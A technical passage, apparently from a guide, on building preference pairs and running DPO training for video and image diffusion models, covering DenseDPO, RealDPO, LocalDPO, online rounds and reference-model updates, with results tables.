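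Here is an invented example for the prompt "a medieval battlefield at dusk":

| Image | Contents | Blood | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two armies facing each other | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| B | Fighting, with visible wounds | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| C | An empty meadow | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| D | A close-up of a severed arm | 1.0 | 0.5 |

For the user who wants no blood, the winner is A, the acceptable image that best matches the prompt. B is a better loser than D because it matches the prompt about as well as A does, so the generator learns mostly from the difference in blood. D also differs from A in framing and subject, so the generator could learn to avoid close-ups rather than blood. For the history teacher, B beats A, so the same two images form a pair with the winner and loser swapped.

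The score has to include how well each candidate matches the prompt. Otherwise, C would score as well as A for the first user, and the generator could learn to produce a meadow for every difficult prompt. The training set also needs harmless prompts and permissive profiles, or the generator may learn to produce cautious outputs for every user.

Profiles require little extra sampling because they can all use the same images. With 1,000 prompts, four images each and 20 profiles, 4,000 images can supply up to 20,000 pairs, one per prompt for each profile. The labels are harder to get right, because a reward model trained on average preferences doesn't capture what a particular user finds acceptable. A few hundred judgments from people who hold the preferences in question would show whether the reward model can apply the profiles.

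## Building video pairs that do not favour stillness

Two clips generated from separate noise samples differ in many ways. For a prompt about a spinning dancer, one clip may show a dancer who barely moves but looks flawless, while the other shows a full spin in which an arm bends the wrong way. Video generators tend to handle slow scenes better than fast ones, so the clip with less movement usually has fewer visible faults, and people who have to pick one winner tend to pick it. DPO then trains on thousands of pairs in which the winner moves less than the loser, and the generator's clips become more static.

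In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on their own text-to-video flow model. They trained it with ordinary DPO on about 10,000 human-labeled pairs and tested it on 419 prompts about human action. Its dynamic degree, VBench's measure of how much clips move, fell from 83.69 to 72.55. Its scores for visual quality and agreement with the prompt rose, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the loss of motion.

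### Reward models favor still clips too

Using a reward model does not necessarily remove the bias towards still clips. Wu and colleagues took 10,000 generated clips and made a frozen copy of each by repeating a single frame for the full five seconds. VisionReward scored the frozen copy higher in 68% to 71% of cases, depending on which frame they repeated. VideoReward did so in 18% to 20%. They attribute the difference to how each model combines its scores. VisionReward fits its weights to people's overall preferences, so it inherits their preference for still clips, while VideoReward takes a plain average.

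This test needs no human labels, so it is worth running on any video scorer before using the scorer to build pairs. A scorer that rejects frozen clips may still prefer slow motion to normal motion, so passing the test is only a minimum requirement.

In *McSc*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a strong negative correlation between their reward model's scores for motion and for visual quality. Pairing the best of several candidates with the worst increases the bias towards stillness. Suppose that, among clips for the same prompt, the amount of motion has a correlation of −0.3 with the total score, and both follow a normal distribution. With two candidates, the winner moves 0.34 standard deviations less than the loser on average. This gap grows to 0.62 between the best and worst of four, and to 1.06 between the best and worst of 16.

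One remedy is to retrain the reward model. *Diffusion-APO* (2026) describes ranking models trained partly on pairs of an artificially slowed clip and a normal-speed clip with equally good individual frames. The clips differ only in motion, so the model has to rank them by motion.

### DenseDPO

DenseDPO changes the clips instead, so that both clips in a pair have about the same motion. It starts from a real video x that matches the prompt and mixes it with two different samples of noise:

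x₁ = (1 − η)·x + η·ε₁

x₂ = (1 − η)·x + η·ε₂

The generator then removes the noise from each mixture. The real video has already supplied the overall motion and layout, which form at high noise, so the two results follow the same movement and differ in details such as hands and faces. Wu and colleagues drew η at random between 0.65 and 0.8, which gives the real video a weight of 0.2 to 0.35. Starting from a mixture also saves some compute, because at η = 0.75 the generator skips the first quarter of its steps.

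Both mixtures need the same η. When Wu and colleagues used different values, the clip with less noise usually won. The DPO loss quickly became small, but the generator's videos did not improve. They suspect that the two noise levels leave different statistical traces in the clips, which the model learned to use to tell winners from losers.

#### Labels for each second

The second change is to label short segments. Because the two clips run in parallel, an annotator can compare the same second of each. Here is an invented pair of five-second clips:

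| Second | Better clip | One label for the whole clip trains toward | Segment labels train toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | First | First |
| 2 | First | First | First |
| 3 | Tie | First | Neither |
| 4 | Second, because the first shows a deformed hand | First, including the hand | Second |
| 5 | Tie | First | Neither |

In more than 60% of the pairs that Wu and colleagues labeled, both videos had winning segments, so the case in the fourth row is common.

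The paper gives two versions of the loss. The printed formula sums the margins of all segments and applies the log-sigmoid once, so the margins of different seconds can offset each other. The pseudo-code applies the log-sigmoid to each frame separately, leaves out ties and averages the rest. The appendix also describes averaging, so the results probably came from the pseudo-code version.

#### Data and results

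Wu and colleagues collected about 55,000 real videos, filtered for quality and motion. For each of 30,000 captions, they generated one pair of videos from separate noise and another, with similar motion, from the partly noised real video. Annotators chose a winner or called a tie, and only about 10,000 pairs in each set had a winner. For DenseDPO, the annotators labeled 10,000 of the similar-motion pairs second by second, which took about as long as labeling 30,000 whole clips. More than 80% of those pairs had at least one segment with a winner.

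All versions used LoRA and the Flow-DPO loss with a constant beta of 500. The first three scores in the table come from VisionReward on VideoJAM-bench, a set of 128 prompts with difficult motion. The 419 action prompts form MotionBench.

| Training | Text alignment | Visual quality | Consistency over time | Dynamic degree, VideoJAM-bench | Dynamic degree, MotionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.770 | 0.192 | 0.354 | 84.16 | 83.69 |
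| Ordinary DPO | 0.867 | 0.371 | 0.636 | 80.25 | 72.55 |
| Similar-motion pairs, one label per clip | 0.843 | 0.341 | 0.602 | 84.69 | 79.95 |
| DenseDPO | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 85.38 | 84.73 |

DenseDPO kept the original model's motion and matched ordinary DPO on nearly everything else, using a third as many labeled pairs. In a user study on the VideoJAM-bench prompts, people found much more motion in DenseDPO's clips than in ordinary DPO's and rated the two about equal otherwise.

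Similar-motion pairs with one label per clip kept most of the motion but improved quality less. Wu and colleagues say this is because the pairs are less varied and most of each loser is good video that closely resembles the winner. A fault in one part of the loser also raises the generator's denoising error in the parts that look fine. DPO raises the loser's error everywhere, so training can make the model worse at realistic content. To test whether a local fault raises error elsewhere, they blurred the center of 5,195 real images, about 6% of each, and ran the image generator FLUX on them. Its error also rose outside the blurred patch, and heavier blur raised it further. They did not train on these images, so the link to the weaker quality results is an inference.

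The benefit seems to come from the finer labels, not from more careful annotation. When Wu and colleagues combined each clip's segment labels into one by majority vote, the results were the same as with ordinary whole-clip labels. DenseDPO also tolerated some wrong labels. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered the visual quality score from 0.376 to 0.368, while flipping 40% lowered it to 0.250. Halving the number of labels lowered it to 0.305.

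### Labeling segments automatically

Shorter clips are much easier for automatic scorers. Wu and colleagues compared several with their annotators' choices, leaving out ties:

| Labeler | One-second segments (%) | Whole five-second clips (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3, shown one segment at a time | 70 | 71 |
| o3, shown the whole clip | – | 53 |
| VisionReward | 72 | 62 |
| VideoReward | 72 | 60 |
| LiFT | 65 | 55 |
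| VideoScore | 61 | 51 |

OpenAI's o3 is a general vision-language model with no training on video preferences. Wu and colleagues had it compare each pair of segments twice, with the order swapped the second time, and recorded a tie if the two answers differed. This raised its accuracy on segments by about ten points. For whole clips, they took a majority vote over the segments.

DenseDPO performed nearly as well with o3's labels as with human labels. Visual quality was 0.368 with o3's labels and 0.376 with human labels, text alignment was 0.842 against 0.863, and consistency over time was 0.598 against 0.632. VisionReward's motion score was 0.672 against 0.680. The o3 version used pairs from all 55,000 videos, 5.5 times as many as the human version, so the comparison shows that using more o3 labels can nearly make up for their errors, not that the labels are as good as people's.

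Pairing clips with similar motion did not fully remove a reward model's bias toward stillness. When VisionReward labeled whole clips in such pairs, the motion score still fell from 0.680 to 0.622. VisionReward and VideoReward were both slightly more accurate than o3 on single segments, but Wu and colleagues did not train on segment labels from either. Training on such labels is the obvious experiment for a developer who already has a video reward model.

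### Pairs with a real video as the winner

DenseDPO still needs a person or a model to compare two generated clips. Several other methods avoid this by making a real video the winner, so the label follows from how they build the pair.

#### RealDPO

*RealDPO* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) pairs each real video, as the winner, with three losing clips that the generator makes from the same caption. The real videos come from RealAction-5K, a small collection of everyday human actions that a vision-language model filtered and people then checked. The method needs no reward model or preference labels. The generator still has to make the losing clips, but they can stay in compressed form because nobody has to watch or score them.

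Cheng and colleagues trained CogVideoX-5B to turn a starting image and a caption into a video. Ten people judged five versions of the model on 18 test cases. RealDPO scored 73.33 for overall quality, compared with 65.56 for the original model, 58.22 for fine-tuning on the real videos and 61.00 for DPO with VideoReward. The paper calls these scores win rates, but they are probably ratings converted to percentages, because they average 65 across the five versions and true win rates would average 50.

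RealDPO left dynamic degree unchanged at 55.56, compared with 50.00 for DPO with VideoReward and 38.89 for LiFT's training method. With 18 test cases, each clip accounts for 5.56 points, so RealDPO led DPO with VideoReward by only one clip. Fine-tuning on the real videos gave the highest dynamic degree, 66.67, but people liked its clips least.

*Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes using the same kind of pair, with a different loss, to avoid reward hacking when post-training a larger video model.

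#### Discriminator-Free DPO

*Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also removes the need to generate videos for the pairs. A program makes the losing videos by playing real ones backwards, shuffling blocks of their frames, blurring them, shifting their colors or adding noise. These edits take almost no GPU time. Making one 720p clip with CogVideoX takes about 550 seconds on an H100 GPU, so generating 40,000 candidates, as many as *VideoDPO* used, would take roughly 6,100 GPU-hours.

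Thirty people rated the results from 1 to 5 for CogVideoX-2B:

| Version | Visual quality | Motion quality | Agreement with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.12 | 2.32 | 3.92 |
| Fine-tuning on real videos | 2.98 | 2.92 | 3.97 |
| Discriminator-Free DPO | 3.51 | 3.93 | 4.02 |

The gain in motion quality is large, and the raters were asked specifically whether the video was almost static. But the study has no automatic benchmark and no comparison with DPO on reward-scored pairs, so it shows only that using edited videos as the losers improves on fine-tuning alone.

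#### LocalDPO

*Mind the Generative Details* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LocalDPO, which uses the generator to damage only part of a real video. A program draws a random closed shape and moves it through the frames. The generator then adds noise to the video, at a level between 0.75 and 0.95, and removes it step by step. After each step, the program replaces everything outside the shape with the original video at the same noise level. The loser is identical to the winner, the original video, except inside the shape, where the generator has redrawn the content with its usual faults.

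The loss has three parts. The main one is a DPO loss that counts errors only inside the shape, and the others are an ordinary DPO loss on the whole video and a small amount of fine-tuning on the real video. Each pair requires generating one video and no scoring, while ordinary DPO in the same experiments required generating three videos per prompt and ranking them with a reward model.

Huang and colleagues made pairs from 63,000 stock videos and trained three generators. LocalDPO raised CogVideoX-5B's total VideoReward score from 9.72 to 10.29, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 9.59. In a study with 20 people, LocalDPO did best on visual and overall quality, with an average win rate of 88.86% in those categories.

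The evidence on motion is weaker. With LocalDPO, VideoReward's motion score rose slightly on CogVideoX-5B, from 1.60 to 1.67, but fell from 0.77 to 0.72 on the smaller CogVideoX-2B, where ordinary DPO raised it to 0.81. No test measured how much the clips moved. LocalDPO also beat a method labeled DenseDPO in these experiments, but that version used a reward model to compare clips generated from separate noise, frame by frame. It left out DenseDPO's partly noised real videos, which are meant to protect motion.

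*Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors* (2026) uses a related construction without a mask. The generator reconstructs a whole real video from a partly noised copy.

### When the pairs are unlike the generator's outputs

When a pair sets a real video against a generated one, the real video is almost certainly better, so the label is very reliable. The generator may still learn little from the pair, because the two videos can also differ in camera grain, compression, color and framing, and the DPO loss can fall just by separating real videos from generated ones. Wu and colleagues saw something similar when the two clips in their pairs had different noise levels.

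Huang and colleagues tested this on CogVideoX-2B:

| Winner | Loser | Aesthetic quality | Imaging quality | VideoReward total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 0.628 | 0.659 | 7.787 |
| Generated | Generated | 0.630 | 0.660 | 7.786 |
| Real | Generated | 0.629 | 0.658 | 7.778 |
| Real | Real, with one region redrawn | 0.650 | 0.708 | 7.857 |

Training on pairs with real videos as winners and fully generated videos as losers left the model performing about as well as before. This seems to contradict RealDPO, but RealDPO's videos covered a narrow subject, and its generator started from an image, which probably made winners and losers more alike.

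The last row combines new pairs with a new loss. Without the part of the loss that focuses on the redrawn region, aesthetic quality was only 0.631, so the pairs alone barely helped. Similarly, in DenseDPO, similar-motion pairs worked best once the labels covered only the seconds that differed. If two clips share most of their content, the loss should leave out the shared part.

Edited losers have the opposite weakness, because they may contain faults that the generator never produces. If 0.1% of a generator's clips mistakenly show people walking backwards, training it never to do this would directly fix one clip in a thousand, and any larger benefit would have to come from improvements in related skills. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their edits imitate generated faults imperfectly. In their survey of video post-training, Li and colleagues correctly credit the method with removing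 the ambiguity of comparing generated clips, but this does not make the edited faults match the generator's own.

The best evidence for using the generator's own faults comes from driving videos. In *GenLPO*, Kuang, Tian and colleagues (2026) generate a street scene from a known layout and use detection software to find missing or misplaced vehicles and static surroundings that warp between frames. They copy those regions from the generated clip into the real video, check that the fault is still there, and use the result as the losing video in the pair.

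They measured FVD, the distance between the features of generated and real videos, where lower is better. For the generator MagicDrive-V2:

| Training | FVD |
|---|---|
| None | 94.84 |
| Fine-tuning on real videos | 92.75 |
| DPO, real against fully generated | 91.13 |
| LocalDPO, random regions | 87.09 |
| Faulty regions, redrawn as in LocalDPO | 83.93 |
| Faulty regions, copied from the generated clip | 81.36 |
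| The same, with pairs renewed during training | 78.24 |

Choosing faulty regions, using the actual faults and renewing the pairs each lowered FVD by about three points. Pairing real videos as winners with fully generated videos as losers again did little better than fine-tuning. The method depends on knowing where every vehicle should be, which a text prompt does not specify. Its detectors can also make mistakes, as a reward model can.

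### When reward-scored pairs are the better choice

Real videos can't cover prompts that nobody has filmed, such as a glass whale swimming over a city, and they are a poor source for animation or other invented styles. Training on them also improves prompt following less. Both clips in a LocalDPO pair show nearly the same content for the same caption, and VideoReward's text score on CogVideoX-2B rose only from 4.87 to 4.90. *VideoDPO*, which uses reward-scored pairs, made its largest gain on agreement with the prompt. Reward-scored pairs are therefore the better choice when the main faults are missing objects or ignored instructions, or when the target preference isn't represented in ordinary footage.

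They also work well if the developer can control for motion. Yang and colleagues kept the usual best-against-worst pairs but weighted the two halves of the DPO loss by motion. The winner's error difference gets the weight

w = 0.5 + σ(g)

where g is the winner's score for object and camera motion minus the loser's. The loser's error difference gets 2 − w. If the clips move equally, both weights are 1. If the winner scores 2 points lower on motion, its weight drops to 0.62 and the loser's rises to 1.38.

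On VideoCrafter2, dynamic degree rose from 42.50 to 43.26 after training, compared with 32.64 for *VideoDPO*, and the VBench total rose from 80.44 to 83.97. It is hard to see why the weights would help preserve motion, because when the winner moves less, the formula weakens the pull toward it but strengthens the push away from the loser, which has more motion. Yang and colleagues also used a new reward model and did not report motion results for that model without the weights, so better labels may explain much of the gain.

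A simpler control is to measure motion with optical flow and reject any pair in which the winner moves much less than the loser. In the walking dog example, a scorer that mainly counts faults could easily have put clip C first, because the dog hardly moves in it. A rule that the winner must move at least 80% as much as the loser would probably exclude the pair with clip C as the winner, and the developer could use clip A instead. For generators that start from an image, Wu and colleagues suggest making both clips from the same image, which should keep their structure similar while allowing more variety than partly noised real videos allow.

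## Running the training and renewing the pairs

A DPO run has six main settings: beta, the learning rate, the batch size, the number of steps, which weights to train, and which noise levels to draw. The larger decision after the first run is whether to keep using the same pairs or make new ones with the improved generator.

### The settings

Beta sets how much a change in denoising error counts in the loss, and the learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. The learning rate needs more care. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2 and measured how often five automatic scorers rated its images above the original model's. With their usual settings, the average win rate was 69.4%. Cutting beta from 5,000 to 1,000 gave 69.5%, but when they raised the learning rate from 10⁻⁸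 to 5 × 10⁻⁸, the model collapsed and its win rate fell to 24.4%.

Published learning rates can be misleading by a factor of a thousand. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, trained the same generator with a listed rate of 10⁻⁸, but they multiply it by the batch size of 2,048, which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Kang and colleagues used the same batch size and report a rate of 2.048 × 10⁻⁸. Judging by the digits, they appear to have done the same multiplication but made a mistake in the exponent. AdamW changes each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so 1,000 steps at the reported rate would change a weight by about 0.00002 at most, which is probably too little to explain their results.

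The same confusion may have affected the *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025), which describes a 30-billion-parameter video generator from the company StepFun. The report argues that a beta of 5,000 inflates the gradients so much that Diffusion-DPO needs a learning rate as low as 10⁻⁸, which makes training slow. StepFun's developers lowered beta, raised the learning rate and saw much faster convergence. The report may well be right about its own model, but Diffusion-DPO's effective learning rate was probably not 10⁻⁸.

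Each pair usually contributes one random noise level per step, so a small batch gives a noisy gradient. Batch size times steps gives the number of pairs processed, counting repeats. *VideoDPO* processed 24,000, or 2.4 passes through 10,000 pairs. Kang and colleagues processed about two million in 1,000 steps, or 2.3 passes through roughly 900,000 pairs. The number of passes is therefore more useful to copy from a recipe than the number of steps.

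LoRA reduces the number of weights to train. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, LoRA at rank 128 trains 1.05 million weights instead of 16.8 million, or about 6% as many. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but takes more memory. LoRA usually works with a higher learning rate than full training. It is also the safer choice for a first attempt, since Liu and colleagues found that training all the weights could make their video model collapse.

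### Published recipes

The recipes below include two newer ones for video. In *Dual-IPO*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained text-to-video models over several rounds. Alibaba tested its 2026 method, *Diffusion-APO*, on image-to-video models.

| Recipe | Generator | Amount of training | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Image models with 2 and 8 billion parameters | 4,000 steps for the smaller, 2,000 for the larger | LoRA, rank 128 |
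| *VideoDPO* | VideoCrafter2 and others | 3,000 steps, batch of 8 | Learning rate 6 × 10⁻⁶, four A100 GPUs |
| *DenseDPO* | A private text-to-video flow model | About 10,000 labeled pairs | Beta 500, LoRA, rank 128 |
| Kang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1,000 steps, batch of 2,048 | Beta 5,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | CogVideoX-2B | About 100,000 pairs per round, batch of 512 | Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁶, later 2 × 10⁻⁵, 128 GPUs |
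| *Diffusion-APO* | Wan2.1, image-to-video | 100 updates with five noise levels each | LoRA, learning rate 10⁻⁴, 192 H200 GPUs |

The two betas in the table are not comparable unless the programs combine the denoising errors in the same way.

For a first run on 10,000 video pairs, I expect most developers to do well with rank-128 LoRA, a constant beta of 500 under the Flow-DPO convention, and two passes through the data. It makes sense to save a copy of the model every few hundred steps and to use any spare runs to test two or three learning rates.

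### Which noise levels to train on

Diffusion-DPO draws noise levels uniformly, but the sampler that generates the videos does not visit them evenly. Many flow samplers shift their steps toward high noise with the formula

t′ = s·t / (1 + (s − 1)·t)

With s = 5, a step planned for t = 0.5 moves to t = 0.83, and 56% of all steps fall above t = 0.8. When training samples t uniformly, only 20% of its updates fall in that range.

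*Diffusion-APO* trains near the noise levels that the sampler visits. For each schedule, it picks s at random from 3, 4, 5 and 6 and adds a small random offset to each level so that the model doesn't fit one exact schedule. Each update sums the gradients from five levels, four at or above 0.8 and one below.

Its developers compared it with ordinary DPO on 19,000 pairs that people had labeled. Ordinary DPO ran for 500 steps and Diffusion-APO for 100 updates of five levels, so both covered the same number of noise levels. Annotators then looked for distortions in clips for 400 prompts:

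| Training | Clips with distortions (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Ordinary DPO | 15 |
| Diffusion-APO without the random shift and offset | 9 |
| Diffusion-APO | 8 |

The improvement is large, but it may not come from matching the sampler. Diffusion-APO does 80% of its training at or above t = 0.8, well above the 43% to 60% of steps that a sampler with a shift between 3 and 6 takes there. Training more at high noise, where layout and movement form, might work just as well without any reference to the sampler. A run that keeps the four-to-one split but draws t uniformly within each range would show whether it does.

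Kang and colleagues also shifted training toward high noise, because they found that implicit rewards are smaller there. Sampling high noise levels more often, with no other change, lowered the average win rate from 69.4% to 67.8%. Once they also updated the reference model during training, the change in sampling made almost no difference, while multiplying the logit by a weight that grows with the noise added 1.9 points. The factor (1 − t)², which hurt text alignment in the Flow-DPO experiment, shrinks as the noise grows, so the two results are consistent about the weighting, but they give less support to changing the sampling alone.

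### How stored pairs go stale

Suppose 10% of a generator's dog clips show an extra leg, and these clips supply many of the losers. After training, perhaps one clip in 200 has the fault. The stored pairs still contain the old losers, but the model now gives those pairs large margins, and a pair with a margin of 4 has a gradient weight of only 0.02. Even a strong gradient would only suppress a fault that is already rare. The most common fault may now be a flickering background, which few of the stored pairs show.

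*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows how this works in a simplified model where each output's probability changes independently of the others. A small training step raises an output's probability if its true win rate against its opponents in the data is higher than the rate the model implies, and lowers it if the true rate is lower. Clip A beats clip D 88% of the time, but the model initially implies 50%, a gap of 38 points. At a margin of 2, the model also implies about 88%, so the pair provides no further training signal.

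In the same simplified model, an output that never appears in the pairs keeps its probability. In a real generator, that probability can change, but the pairs contain no comparison that would show whether the change is an improvement.

StepFun's developers generated several videos per prompt with Step-Video-T2V, had people rate them, and trained the model with DPO. The gains leveled off once the model could easily distinguish the preferred videos from the rejected ones. The *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* attributes this to outdated pairs, which still came from earlier versions of the model even though distortions had become rare after several rounds of training.

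As a remedy, the report proposes training a reward model on the human labels and using it to score and rank new samples during training. People occasionally label some of the newer samples, and the developers fine-tune the reward model on those labels so that it keeps up with the generator. The report gives no figures alongside this proposal. Its diagnosis is plausible, but gains would also level off on new pairs if they were too easy, because new pairs only help when the two clips are hard for the current model to tell apart.

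### One online round

A round of online training repeats the basic procedure with the current generator and adds a decision about the reference:

1. **Sample.** Draw a batch of prompts and generate several outputs for each with the current generator.
2. **Score.** Run the reward model on all of them.
3. **Pair.** Choose a winner and a loser for each prompt, with the same checks on ties, motion and conflicting scores as for the first set of pairs.
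4. **Train.** Run DPO on the new pairs for a fixed number of steps.
5. **Decide about the reference.** Keep the original generator as the reference, or replace it with the model just trained.
6. **Check.** Compare the new generator with the previous one on separate prompts, and test the reward model on a few of the new outputs.

Rounds can be any length. At one extreme, the program generates a new pair for every update. At the other, developers make tens of thousands of pairs, train on them for days and then start again, which people often call iterative DPO. Short rounds keep the data fresher, but long rounds are easier to organize because sampling and training can run as separate jobs and somebody can inspect the pairs in between.

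*Diffusion-APO* describes OnlineVPO, a method for video diffusion models, as combining sampling during training with periodic updates of the reference model. Without these steps, the preference pairs and the reference model would stay tied to an earlier version of the generator.

### Online against stored pairs

Hu and colleagues compared the two approaches on Stable Diffusion 1.5. For the online version, the current model generated eight images per prompt with only 10 denoising steps. Five scorers ranked the eight images, and the images with the best and worst average rank became the pair. The offline version trained on Pick-a-Pic, whose labels come from people. The table shows how often each scorer preferred the trained model's image to the original's. It also includes supervised fine-tuning on only the winners:

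| Scorer | Online DPO (%) | Offline DPO (%) | Winners only, online (%) | Winners only, offline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 77.4 | 73.3 | 40.4 | 73.4 |
| HPSv2 | 82.5 | 69.8 | 46.6 | 80.7 |
| CLIP | 60.0 | 57.1 | 55.0 | 56.3 |
| ImageReward | 81.0 | 61.7 | 53.2 | 74.9 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 73.4 | 63.4 | 59.3 | 71.7 |

Online DPO did better than offline DPO on all five measures, by as much as 19 points on ImageReward. But the five scorers that judged the results also labeled the online pairs, while people labeled the offline pairs. I don't think we can learn much from this comparison about the effect of using fresh images. Relabeling the stored pairs with the same five scorers would have made it fair.

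In the last two columns, fine-tuning on the winners worked badly with online images, because images made in 10 steps are poor and the model learns to imitate them. DPO can still use them, since it only needs one image to be better than the other. With the higher-quality stored images, fine-tuning on the winners beat DPO on four of the five measures.

Stored and fresh data can also take turns. The developers of *Diffusion-APO* trained Wan2.2 in three stages of 300 updates each:

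| Stage | Pairs | Distorted clips afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14.0 |
| Online | Two new clips per prompt, ranked by a vision-language model | 7.5 |
| Half-online | One stored clip against one new clip | 7.5 |
| Offline | 50,000 pairs labeled by people | 5.0 |

The half-online stage was meant to improve how well clips follow instructions, and in a blind comparison the new model won 86 times, tied 148 times and lost 22 times. The stage labels pairs without a scorer, marking the new clip as the loser if people had judged the stored clip good and as the winner if they had judged it bad. As the generator improves, more new clips will be better than stored clips that people judged good, and this rule will mislabel all of them.

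The results of the last stage suggest that human labelers catch faults the ranking model misses. But the stages always ran in this order, so 300 more online updates might have helped as well.

### Whether to move the reference

With a fixed reference, every round penalizes the model for its full distance from the original generator. Replacing the reference with the trained model resets that distance to zero. At the optimum, the first round multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r/β). If the result becomes the new reference, the second round multiplies by exp(r/β) again, for a total of exp(2r/β), which is the same optimum as a single round with half the β.

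In the three-output example at β = 1, output C started with a probability of 0.2:

| Rounds with a new reference each time | Probability of C | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.529 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.801 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.925 | 1.29 |

With a fixed reference, C would stay at 0.529 however many rounds followed. Both cases assume that every round reaches its optimum and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Moving the reference therefore amounts to lowering beta gradually, with no limit on the total drift.

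Kim and colleagues analyze the same process in a toy model whose output is a single number and whose reward falls with the squared distance from a target. If beta is twice the initial variance of the outputs, both the variance and the distance between the average output and the target shrink to a half, a third and a quarter of their starting values after one, two and three rounds. Each round therefore moves the average output less than the one before, and the outputs lose variety even though the reward in this model is perfect.

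Kang and colleagues updated the reference model during a single run on stored pairs, copying the trained model into it every 32, 64 or 128 steps. Frequent copying alone ruined the images, because the reference lost the ability to produce plausible ones and could no longer constrain the trained model. To prevent this, they compared the reference's denoising error with the original model's on a few preferred images from the batch, which gave a rough estimate of the KL divergence. Once the estimate passed a threshold (0.005 for Stable Diffusion 1.5), they stopped updating the reference for the rest of the run.

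This raised the average win rate from 69.4% to 76.8%, the largest gain from any part of the method. Resetting the reference to the original model at the threshold, instead of freezing it, gave only 69.6%. None of this used new images. Copying probably helps because it sets all the margins back to zero, so pairs that had almost stopped contributing regain their full weight. The lower effective beta may also matter. Cutting beta to 1,000 directly didn't help, but about 30 copies in one run could lower the effective beta by much more than a factor of five.

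Hu and colleagues use two references, the original model and the previous version of the trained one. The loss replaces the single reference error with a weighted average of the two models' denoising errors. With equal weights, the average win rate on Pick-a-Pic prompts was 78.5%, compared with 74.8% for online DPO with only the original reference. ImageReward was 0.69 with only the original, 0.89 with equal weights and 0.81 with eight-ninths of the weight on the previous model. I'd start with the fixed reference, which is the easiest to reason about, and try equal weights if progress stops early.

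### Dual-IPO, round by round

*Dual-IPO* renews both the pairs and the reward model. Yang and colleagues began with 6,000 human-labeled pairs of clips from CogVideoX-2B and fine-tuned a vision-language model on them as the reward model. In each round, the generator made eight clips per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom clips became a pair. The loss also included ordinary fine-tuning on the top clips and on real videos.

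To refresh the reward model, they had it judge new clips several times and took the majority vote. They kept the labels it was most confident about, around 20,000 per round, and retrained the model on them along with the original human labels. A model that learns from its own labels can reinforce its mistakes, so they tested each update against a separate set of human rankings. They accepted the update only if agreement stayed above 75%, and reversed it if the generator's VBench scores fell.

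VBench totals for CogVideoX-2B rose in every round:

| Round | VBench total | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.91 | – |
| 1 | 81.69 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 82.42 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 82.74 | 0.32 |

These gains may not come from DPO. Yang and colleagues also tested KTO, which learns from single outputs marked good or bad, and an appendix lists nearly the same detailed scores for KTO. In a direct comparison after three rounds, DPO scored 82.42 and KTO scored 82.47. Neither matches the 82.74 above.

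Much of the first round's gain also depended on the real videos. Without them, the total score rose by 0.26 to 81.17, instead of by 0.78. Fine-tuning on real videos alone lowered the score to 80.63, so real videos and preference pairs seem to work better together.

One experiment compared training with a refreshed reward model and with the old one between the third and fourth rounds. The VBench total rose to 82.91 with the refreshed model and fell to 82.33 with the old one. This is the most direct evidence for refreshing the reward model, but the difference is about half a point and seems to come from one run of each. VBench is also not an independent measure here, because its scores were used to decide when to refresh the reward model and which updates to keep. In a separate human evaluation, the trained model beat the original on motion, realism and agreement with the prompt, although 40.5%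 of the comparisons on agreement were ties.

### What a round costs and when to stop

Yang and colleagues report that one round took about two weeks on 128 GPUs, or 43,000 GPU-hours if all of them ran throughout. The third round raised the VBench score by 0.32 points. Refreshing the reward model took about a day on eight A100s, or 192 GPU-hours. Nearly all the compute goes to generating and evaluating videos, so a developer who is already running a new round has little reason to cut compute on the reward model. The full *Diffusion-APO* pipeline, including a last stage that makes the generator faster, took about 64,000 GPU-hours.

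A smaller round is possible. A new set of clips the size of *VideoDPO*'s would take the 667 GPU-hours estimated earlier, plus training.

Sampling also takes much longer than training for images, though both are faster than for video. At the H200 speeds given earlier, generating eight candidates with 10 denoising steps each takes about 1.1 seconds, while a DPO update on the resulting pair takes 0.09 seconds. Using each new pair at five noise levels, as *Diffusion-APO* does, provides more training from the same sampling. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that DPO can also work with quickly made, rather poor images, though for video, using few denoising steps could introduce faults that the finished generator doesn't have.

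The reward model's score is a poor basis for deciding when to stop training. When Yang and colleagues trained the video model Wan-1.3B for an extra round, its VBench total only went from 88.32 to 88.33, while the reward model's score kept rising. Their rule is to stop when VBench, human comparisons and the reward model's agreement with people have all stopped improving, regardless of the reward score.

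Before paying for another round, a developer can partly check whether it will help by generating a few hundred new pairs and having people compare enough of them to get 100 clear preferences. If the reward model agrees with only 60 of the 100, its true accuracy on the new clips is somewhere between 50% and 70%, and it needs new human labels before it labels more pairs. If people call most of the best-against-worst pairs ties, the current prompts have become too easy, and another round on them would mostly train on noise. Harder prompts may still produce clips that people can tell apart.

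## Keeping the preferred outputs from getting worse

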